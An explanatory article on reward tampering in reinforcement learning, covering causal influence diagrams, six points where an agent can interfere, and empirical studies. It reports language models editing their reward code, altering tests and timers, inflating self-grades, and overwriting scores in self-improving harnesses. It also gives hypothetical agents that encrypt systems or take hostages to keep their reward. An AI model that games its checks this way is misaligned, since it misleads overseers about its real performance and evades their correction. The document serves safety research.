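# Where in the causal chain reward tampering happens

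## Reward as a causal chain, and how to read the diagrams

Reward tampering is an artificial agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its own reward (the reward process). The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer specifies a task through numerical rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that makes their total as large as possible. The reward process is physical. Sensors register what happened, a program (the reward function) scores the readings, a place in memory holds the score, and people often supply judgements that update the program. Tampering with this process is different from scoring well on a badly chosen but intact reward function.

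*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes reward tampering in terms of cause and effect. An action can raise the reward through the task or through the machinery that scores it. To tell which of these routes are open to an agent, we need the basic model of reinforcement learning and a way to diagram what can affect what.

### The agent and its reward

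*Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the standard textbook model, in which an agent and an environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and delivers a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent aims for a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the long run. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

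One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The designer chooses these rewards, and the robot learns from them how to divide its time.

Sutton and Barto also draw a boundary between agent and environment, counting anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent. So is the computation of reward, even though they grant that it presumably happens inside the body of the robot or animal, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

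That is a convention for drawing the model, and it does not constrain the hardware. It causes few problems for a program that learns chess on a simulated board, because no sequence of legal moves can change the code that awards the win. It is harder to justify when an agent can run commands on a computer or talk to the person who rates its work. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the convention the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. They argue that it fails in many real settings because the agent and the feedback mechanism are part of the same causally connected world. Their example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The assistant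 has then influenced the source of its reward without breaking into anything.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about himself as part of the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to optimise and is made of the same kind of parts. The textbook agent is like Alexei. An agent like Emmy can act on the device that computes her reward, just as she can act on other objects in her environment.

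Everitt and colleagues state that tampering is possible only if the agent takes its reward-seeking actions in the same environment that contains the reward computation. They model an agent that keeps learning while deployed, where this is most obviously true. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on data gathered beforehand, but leave the details open.

Part of the problem has an older name, wireheading, which goes back to an experiment on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions works as a reward. The discovery was an accident. In a passage reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), Olds recalled that one electrode missed its target in the midbrain and landed in another nerve pathway, and that the rat carrying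 it kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received a shock. A rat given a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. In another test, Olds withheld food for 24 hours and then put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to that point, stopped, and never went on to the food.

Normally a rat has to find food and eat it before the reward pathway responds. The electrode stimulated the pathway directly, so the rat didn't have to eat. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella for people with such an implant, and AI researchers adopted the word for systems that take control of their own reward signal. They have used it loosely, sometimes for tampering with the reward program and sometimes for any shortcut to reward.

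### Intended and observed reward

A plain MDP contains one reward, so it offers no way to describe a reward that has gone wrong. Everitt and colleagues split it in two. The intended reward is the number that would track the designer's task. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives. Both come from the same template R, filled in with different settings:

intended reward: R∗ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

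observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Sₜ is the state at time t, and Θ (theta) denotes the parameters that determine the reward function R. Θ∗ denotes the parameter values that express what the designer wants, and Θₜ denotes the values in the running program at time t. The agent cannot affect Θ∗, but Θₜ is data on a computer, which a user or the agent can change from one step to the next.

A small gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles, illustrates the difference. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designer wants only diamonds there. At each step, the program calculates the reward by multiplying the number of diamonds in the goal area by one parameter and the number of rocks by another, then adding the results. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out swapped. The agent can correct both by visiting the user's tile. Two other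 tiles represent the parameters, and whenever the agent steps on one, that parameter flips between +1 and −1.

If the agent flips the diamond parameter, leaves the rock parameter alone, and pushes one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, both parameters are +1 and the observed reward is 3 per step. The intended reward for the same state is 1 − 2 = −1. Had the agent let the user correct the program and then delivered only the diamond, both rewards would have been 1. A standard reward maximiser predicts the rewards it will receive and acts to maximise their sum. It therefore does best by setting both parameters to +1 and pushing all the diamonds and rocks into the goal area.

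Kumar and colleagues make a similar split by separating two roles of reward in an ordinary MDP. Reward measures how well a policy performs the task, and it is also the signal from which the agent learns. The measure is part of the task's definition, so the agent can't alter it. The signal comes from a device or a person in the world. Their formalism adds a corruption function, which takes the true feedback and the state of the world and returns the feedback the agent receives.

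### Causal influence diagrams

Whether an agent gains by changing Θₜ depends on what can affect what, which a causal influence diagram shows. Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system has reason to do, given its objective and its environment.

The diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Square nodes are decisions. Diamond nodes are utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Round nodes are chance events, which include everything else in the model. A solid arrow into a round or diamond node means the node at its tail can causally affect the node at its head. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's tail when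 it chooses. The agent's policy can depend only on values linked to the decision in this way.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the notation with a fitness app. The app recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve the user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how physically active the user is. The app cannot measure activity, but it receives a step count from a tracker. Solid arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from step count to calorie intake because the app has the step count when it makes its recommendation. No dotted arrow runs from activity to calorie intake because the app has to infer activity from steps.

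Missing arrows carry much of the information in these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation to study how one might train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In its example of a weather-reporting system, no arrow leads from sunshine to the training objective, because the developers have no measurement of sunshine and so cannot make the reward depend on it directly.

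An MDP takes only a few nodes. The agent sees state S₁ and picks action A₁. Together these determine the next state S₂, and S₂ determines the reward R₂. The part that matters is the chain

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

which continues through S₂ → S₃ → R₃ for later rewards. Every route from an action to a reward passes through the state of the world, and in the gridworld that means pushing objects into the goal area.

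Next comes a node for the scoring program. Θ₂ has a solid arrow to R₂, because the program's settings help determine the number. It has arrows coming in from Θ₁, since settings persist, and from Θ∗, since the user's corrections carry information about what the user wants. It also has one from A₁, because the agent can walk onto a parameter tile. That last arrow opens a second route:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

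*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account of this diagram by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, colours the routes through the state green and those through Θ red. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward through the green routes. But both kinds of route end in the same node, and a standard reward maximiser's objective doesn't favour either. Sensors, human feedback and the agent's beliefs can also have their own nodes.

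### Reading incentives from the arrows

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it leads to reward. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the agent must be able to cause an event, and that event must raise the observed reward. In a diagram, each condition needs a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forwards. Influencing a node X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its utilities.

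*Agent Incentives* proves the theorem behind this rule for diagrams with a single decision. Suppose X alone responded as if the agent had decided differently, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on X. By the theorem, a graph permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility.

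They apply the theorem to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, but the posts cannot change them, so they are not on any path from the decision to the reward. The opinions the user holds after reading the posts are on such a path, and the system can earn more reward by shifting them, for instance if emotional users click more predictably. As a remedy, the designers could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to reward. The posts may still change people's minds as a side effect, but doing so no longer increases the system's reward.

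A different rule applies when every path from a node X to a utility passes through at least one of the agent's own actions. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for X is then to make it more informative about something else. In the fitness app, the step count affects the user's fitness only by informing the recommendation, so better tracker firmware would be useful, but faking the count would only make the recommendation worse. Physical activity has its own arrow to fitness, so raising it would improve fitness directly. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call the incentive on the step count an incentive for information and the one on physical activity an incentive for direct control. The rule also covers a camera that only the agent looks through. If the reward function reads the same camera, a path from camera to reward bypasses the agent's actions, and the rule does not rule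 out tampering.

Both rules can only exclude incentives. If no directed path exists, no choice of probabilities or reward values can produce the incentive. If a path does exist, the effect may still be zero, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it even though the path through Θ is still there. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ therefore shows only that tampering might increase reward. The numbers in the gridworld, 3 against 1, show that it does. A graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether a particular system is capable enough to act on it.

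A proof that an incentive is absent is also only as reliable as the diagram it uses. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by pressing buttons in a particular sequence. A designer who didn't know about the bug would draw no arrow from the buttons to the program that keeps the score. By valid reasoning from this false diagram, the designer would conclude that a game-playing agent could gain nothing by using the buttons to change that program. *Agent Incentives* lists the need to know the causal structure among the method's limits. Everitt and colleagues consider this less of a problem for AI systems than for most causal models, since many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. But nobody designed the Mario bug, and an agent that searches widely for reward is well placed to find such unintended arrows.

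## Six places to interfere

The diagrams so far have a node for the scoring program but none for the sensors that feed it or for the agent's beliefs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, add these parts and number the unintended arrows that run into them from the agent's action. They start from AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI stands outside its environment, and its actions can affect only the state of the world. Majha and colleagues then place the agent's components inside the environment, a few at a time, where its actions can reach them. Six end up exposed:

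1. The reward signal rₜ, the number the agent receives at time t. On a computer, it sits in a place in memory, the reward register.
2. The reward function Rₜ, the program that computes this number.
3. The observation oₜ, the reading the sensors deliver.
4. The observation function Oₜ, which turns the state of the world into a reading. On a robot, this is the camera and its software.
5. The belief bₜ, the agent's current estimate of the state of the world.
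6. The belief-update function Bₜ, the procedure that turns observations into beliefs.

### Which arrows matter

Under the directed-path rule, the agent can gain from changing one of these components only if that component also affects the reward. Majha and colleagues show this with four graphs.

In the first graph, the state of the world produces the reward and the observation separately. The agent can gain by overwriting the reward signal, but it has no reason to overwrite the observation, because only the agent uses it and a false reading would mislead the agent. The second graph adds the reward function and the observation function, both of which a human designer supplies. The agent can now also gain by rewriting the reward function, but it still has no reason to rewrite the observation function.

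The third graph drops the assumption that the reward function has direct access to the world. A program has to work from some reading of the world, so the reward becomes

rₜ = Rₜ(oₜ)

and both observation arrows start to matter. Some observation, call it o_max, gets the highest score. The agent can feed itself o_max directly, or it can alter the observation function so that every state of the world produces o_max.

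In the fourth graph, the reward function scores the agent's beliefs instead:

rₜ = Rₜ(bₜ)

This design is meant to address the problem that a robot penalised for seeing dirt can gain by closing its eyes. A robot penalised for believing there is dirt gains nothing by doing so, provided it updates its beliefs sensibly, because closing its eyes gives it no evidence that the floor is clean. But the belief is also stored somewhere, and it now has a path to the reward. Observations still have a path too, through the beliefs they inform. In this last graph, the directed-path rule no longer excludes any of the six places.

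### One robot, six ways to score zero

Suppose a cleaning robot has 10 pieces of dirt left on the floor, and its reward at each step is minus the number of pieces counted. The reward function counts the dirt in the camera image for links 1 to 4 and uses the robot's own estimate for links 5 and 6.

| Link | What the robot does | Number of pieces scored | Observed reward | Dirt on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
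| None | Picks up all the dirt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Reward signal | Writes 0 over the stored −10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Reward function | Edits the program to return 0 for any count | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3. Observation | Replaces the camera image with a picture of a clean floor | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4. Observation function | Edits the camera software to output a clean floor for any scene | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5. Belief | Writes "0 pieces" over its stored estimate of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
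| 6. Belief-update function | Edits the update procedure to conclude "0 pieces" from any image | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The intended reward, which tracks the real floor, is 0 in the first row and −10 in the other six.

Cleaning and tampering both end at an observed reward of 0, so a reward maximiser's choice depends on how quickly each reaches it. If the robot collects one piece per step, its rewards over ten steps are −9, −8 and so on up to 0, for a total of −45. If it rewrites the reward function in one step instead, the total is 0. Tampering still gives a higher total than cleaning if the edit takes five steps (−40) but a lower one if it takes six (−50), although the causal graph is the same in every case.

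The changes also differ in how long they last. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that corrupting the reward signal affects only the current time step, while changing the reward function may have a lasting effect. If three more pieces of dirt fall, the robot that overwrote its register will find −13 there at the next step and have to overwrite it again, while the robot that edited the program will keep receiving 0.

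### Simulations of the first four links

The first simulation of this kind appeared in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that presents a browser program for running approximations of AIXI in small gridworlds. The agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Aslanides added a blue tile that, once visited, replaced every later reward with the largest number the program could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six steps ahead, and it searched for the dispenser until the blue tile came within that range, then went straight there. From then on every action earned the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

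Majha and colleagues used this to test link 1 and built three more versions of the tile. The first replaces the reward function with one that gives every state the maximum reward. The second replaces all future observations, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by reward dispensers. The third alters the observation function to make every location look like a dispenser. The simulated agent tampered in each version. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they tampered consistently once they could plan far enough ahead.

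They ran no simulation of links 5 and 6, so their case for belief tampering rests on the graph alone. The four simulations are also a narrow test, because the agent starts out knowing the position of every tile except the dispenser and needs only a single step onto the blue tile to tamper. The results show that a capable planner takes such an opportunity when it already knows about it, but not whether an agent would discover one by itself.

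### Checking a design node by node

Everitt and Hutter use the causal graph to audit an agent's design. The designer first draws a graph of the agent and its environment, with a node for everything the agent can influence, including its own components. The designer then asks a few questions about each node. If the node is a function, could someone have specified it wrongly, could it receive misleading input, and could the agent or anything else modify it? If the node is a signal or a state, could it be misleading, and could anything modify it inappropriately?

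Their examples for sensors show why the questions need to be separate. A self-driving car's GPS receiver might have a bug that makes the car appear to have arrived when it hasn't, which is a misspecified observation function. A vacuum cleaner penalised for seeing dirt might point its camera at the clean part of the room, which makes the observation misleading even though the camera is intact. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime might short-circuit its cameras so that they record no crime. Only the surveillance system damages its equipment, so a designer who looked only for broken or altered components would miss the other two.

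The audit also finds nodes missing from the six-link map. Majha and colleagues assume that a human writes the reward function once and then leaves. Everitt and Hutter consider two other arrangements. In the first, a person gives the reward directly, so the person and what the person sees become nodes. Their example is a household robot whose owner sends rewards over a secure, encrypted channel, using a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum. In the second, the system keeps learning its reward function from human feedback, so the feedback data becomes a node. Their example is an AI that manages a city according to preferences residents submit online, and discovers that it can submit preferences itself.

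Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that most of these cases are hypothetical. They also note a limitation of the method, which assumes that the agent and the designer agree on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation. Subtle errors could arise if they don't.

### Three vocabularies

A 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the source of most of the previous section's diagrams, has superseded Everitt and Hutter's report. Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the program that computes the reward, its output or any feedback that updates it. In input tampering, which they call "RF-input tampering", the agent interferes with the information the program receives about the world.

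Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides the subject differently in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, into an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is that a standard reward maximiser has an incentive to hack whatever system feeds it rewards. It is easy because a known design change removes the incentive by having the agent score its plans with its current utility function instead of predicting future rewards. The hard problem arises when that utility function is supposed to capture what a human wants. The designer then has to define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

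| Link | Everitt and Hutter | Everitt and colleagues | *Stable Pointers to Value II* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | Reward corruption | Reward function tampering (wireheading) | Easy problem |
| 2. Reward function | Reward function corruption | Reward function tampering (wireheading) | Easy problem |
| Human feedback (not numbered) | Data corruption | Reward function tampering (feedback tampering) | Hard problem |
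| 3. Observation | Observation corruption | Input tampering | Separate problem of environmental goals |
| 4. Observation function | Observation function corruption | Input tampering | Separate problem of environmental goals |
| 5. Belief | No category | No category of its own | No category |
| 6. Belief-update function | No category | Changes to the predictive model, treated as a complication of belief-based reward | No category |

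The word "wireheading" causes the most confusion. Majha and colleagues use it for all six links, Everitt and colleagues mention it only for the reward program and its output, and Demski extends it to feedback. Demski's hard problem therefore concerns a different link from overwriting a register, and is not a harder version of the same problem.

Fooling the sensors falls outside both of Demski's problems. His example is a system that learns from pictures to recognise a finished bridge and then plays a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. An agent that scores plans with its current utility function has the same incentive as an ordinary reward maximiser to do this if that function takes camera images as input.

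### What makes something the reward function

All three vocabularies assume that someone has already labelled the components, but a bare Markov decision process (MDP) has no such labels. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent can change two parameters of its reward program by stepping on tiles. If we treat those parameters as part of the state, like the positions of the rocks, the reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, and the agent can't tamper with it. An agent that sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area has then solved the decision process. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward function tampering can't be determined from a standard MDP. The modeller has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function, and under what conditions the designer expects it to stay correct or become correct. In the gridworld, those conditions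 are that the agent doesn't avoid the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles, and breaking either one counts as tampering.

The word "inappropriate" in the definition of reward tampering comes from the same source. Majha and colleagues define wireheading without reference to a designer's expectations, and they concede that their definition may include some desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving how it collects data. A robot that wipes its dirty lens acts on link 4, and its owner would approve.

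Some of the labels can come from experiments. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

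A second experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that tests like these identify the correct decision and utility nodes under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

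For the cleaning robot, the equivalent would be to disconnect the camera's count from the floor. If the robot's behaviour then no longer depended on where dirt fell, the clean floor had only been a means to a good count. The experimenter would usually have to retrain the robot to find out, because a policy that has finished learning doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues generally treat the training process as the agent rather than the finished policy. The experiment would show what the system optimises but not what the designer wanted, so it can't replace the designer's half of the labelling.

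The method also exposes a weakness in the path rule. *Agent Incentives* removed a recommender system's incentive to shift opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that a prediction model trained on past clicks reflects how people's opinions shift after they see recommended posts. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. On this reading, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way even though the diagram has no path for it. They conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only when the rules governing the non-decision nodes don't depend on one another or on the agent's policy.

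The result of these experiments also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if the true utility is missing from the model, their procedure labels its causes as utilities instead. If the cleaning robot's model omits the reward register, the camera count becomes the utility. If it also omits the count, the robot appears to pursue a clean floor, and the model contains no reward process to tamper with. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on such choices. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) adds that if any utility function is allowed, any variable that sets how another behaves can be viewed as an agent.

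MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables count as mechanisms, and that whether the same mouse counts as an agent can depend on how one writes the model. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no classification with a score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. With two options, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

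One of their theorems shows that if a system's choices affect one variable only through another, the system never scores higher for goals about the later variable than for goals about the earlier one. So as long as the cleaning robot can change its reward only by changing the floor, its behaviour supports the hypothesis that it wants a clean floor at least as strongly as it supports the hypothesis that it wants reward. To tell which it wants, an observer would have to see what the robot does when it can get one without the other.

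## The stored reward and the scoring code

The most direct way for an agent to get reward without doing the task is to act at the end of the chain, by changing the stored number or the program that computes it. Everitt and Hutter illustrate tampering with the stored number using an automated system administrator, a reinforcement learner that looks after a computer's memory, storage and network. While examining a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that rises and falls with its own reward. It changes the variable to push its reward far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key to stop anything from lowering the number. In their example of tampering with the scoring program, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns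 the maximum.

The administrator needs the encryption because the scoring program would otherwise replace the number at the next step, whereas an edit to the program would last. A developer can detect such an edit by comparing the program with a clean copy. But if the agent has overwritten only the number, the program is intact, so the developer has to recompute the score from the original inputs to detect the change.

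In today's software, both links are often ordinary files. An AI agent that writes code may work in the same folder as the script that tests its code and the file that stores the result. The script acts as the reward function, and the file acts as the register.

### Any history with maximal reward is optimal

Everitt and Hutter represent a standard reward maximiser as an agent that ranks histories, meaning complete sequences of actions, observations and rewards, by a discounted sum:

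U = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each reward r lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ (gamma) is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Any history in which every reward equals 1 is provably optimal for this agent. This holds whether the agent got there by corrupting its observations, the stored reward, the reward function, its own decision rule, or several of these at once.

No reward can exceed 1, so U can't exceed γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). A history in which every reward is 1 reaches this maximum. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 9. Only the rewards in the formula vary between histories, so a cleaning robot that earns a 1 at every step gets 9 whether it does so by keeping the floor spotless or by rewriting its program. Everitt and Hutter prove matching results for agents that receive their rewards from a person and for agents that learn a reward function from feedback.

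According to the theorem, successful tampering earns the same reward as perfect work. Tampering therefore earns more than honest work only when honest work earns less than the maximum, as it usually does. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this. They assume that one tampering action is available in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for even one step before tampering from then on loses at least 1 − r_task compared with an agent that tampers from the start. If honest work yields 0.8, each honest step loses 0.2. The first assumption is the demanding one, because it rules out tampering that takes time, fails, or requires the agent to reach a particular state first.

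Everitt and Hutter's theorem holds even if the reward function punishes tampering. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.9. With the present step counted in full, an honest future is worth 5. If the program gives the tampering step the lowest possible score, 0, and the agent receives 1 at every later step, tampering is worth 9. A designer who allowed negative rewards could set a penalty large enough to make tampering worth less than honest work. But the penalty applies only if the original program is still running when the step is scored, and the agent may have replaced it by then. Everitt and Hutter conclude that punishment is a poor defence against agents with a high ability to corrupt their rewards, which leaves open the possibility that it works on weaker agents.

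A reward maximiser also wouldn't protect its reward function to preserve its goals. Its goal is to maximise the sum of whatever rewards it receives, and changing the program that produces them doesn't change that goal. An agent that scored its plans with its current reward function would have a reason to protect that function.

All of this applies to ideal agents, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that practical agents are rarely ideal. A learning system improves by repeating what has earned reward before, so a shortcut it never tries does not affect what it learns.

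### Whether training finds the shortcut

A model is unlikely to try editing its own reward code at random. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would do so after learning easier kinds of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by an unintended route, with or without tampering. They trained models on a curriculum, a series of tasks in which such hacking earned reward. In an early task, a model could earn reward by telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task gave the model access to the code that computed its own reward. The researchers did no training on that task, so any tampering there had carried over from the others.

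After the full curriculum, the model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the curriculum model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

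The experiment shows that gaming can spread from flattery to the reward function. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers laid out the steps themselves. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) criticise the whole field on similar grounds. They rated 19 studies on whether each measured the intended behaviour, covered its full range, and would generalise to real use. No study scored highly on the last criterion. For reward hacking, they found two studies with converging results, including a progression from simple gaming to reward tampering, but the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. They therefore called the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence,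 not the likelihood of the risk. They considered only models available up to mid-2025.

Africa and Ting's experiment is even more artificial, but it isolates the stored reward. A language model answers a question, then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. In the first condition, that grade is the reward. In the second, the model still grades itself, but the reward is an external score. In the third, the model writes no grade and receives the external score. The first two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward. Africa and Ting describe the grade as an observation that the model controls. In terms of the six links, the model in the first condition writes directly to the reward register.

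They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. On the summary task, when the model's own grade set the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grade, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

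Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of it was overconfidence and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, inflation was about 0.20 with control of the reward and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task. Because the experimenters gave the models control of the reward, the results only show how readily training exploits a link in the causal chain that is already open to tampering.

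MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a setup closer to ordinary practice, with coding tasks from the real training of models at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then on the tasks themselves. One cheat altered the success signal that the tests return, and another altered the program that reports test results. A third changed neither, but gave the tests a misleading answer to check. The model learned to cheat, and once its cheating succeeded in more than 2% of attempts, its misalignment scores rose on all six evaluations, one of which measured whether it would sabotage safety research. For comparison, they ran the same training with cheating discouraged.

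They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread, though the model still cheated. What the model learned from tampering therefore depended partly on whether it had reason to treat tampering as forbidden. The tasks were real, but the model got the cheats from the documents and didn't have to discover them.

### Altered scoring code without a curriculum

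METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, encountered tampering during its normal tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 might have cheated more often on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program.

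These cases involve different links in the causal chain. Sometimes o3 altered the code that graded its work, and sometimes it altered the timer that measured its program's speed. Strictly, a timer is a sensor, but this one was part of the scoring software. In other runs, o3 found the reference answer and submitted it, which left the reward process intact. The 30% figure includes these runs, so the rate of tampering is lower.

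Cheating on this scale makes ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later found that models did not reliably admit to attempts at cheating and called such attempts wrong in fewer than half of cases. A model's written reasoning helps more, but it is also incomplete. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes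 contain an explicit rationale.

In a self-improving agent, an altered scoring program can pass to every later version, whereas in tests like METR's it affects one run. Such an agent repeatedly rewrites its own harness, the program that gives a language model tools, runs it on tasks, and scores and records the results. An optimisation loop then keeps the versions that score best. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for edits that make an agent look better without making it more capable, or that break an integrity rule, for instance by accessing data without permission. In their opening example, a mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the agent's accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before it is saved to disk.

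They sort these edits by the part of the harness that fails. Two of their five categories closely match the links discussed here. "Evaluation" turns outputs into scores, as a reward function does, and "recording" stores the results, as a register does. The other three cover running an agent version, selecting versions, and passing material on to later iterations.

To choose an auditor, Wang and colleagues had one language model plant pairs of edits in real code changes. One edit in each pair tampered with the harness, and the other did a similar job in the same place but was harmless. They chose GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheap model that found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Luna then examined published records from four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspace but do not evolve their own harness.

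| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Part of the harness that stands out | Findings still active in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Execution (42% of findings) | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 on average |
| DGM | 63.1% | Recording (30%) | 3.5 on average |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Execution (41%) | 1.0 on average |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 on average |

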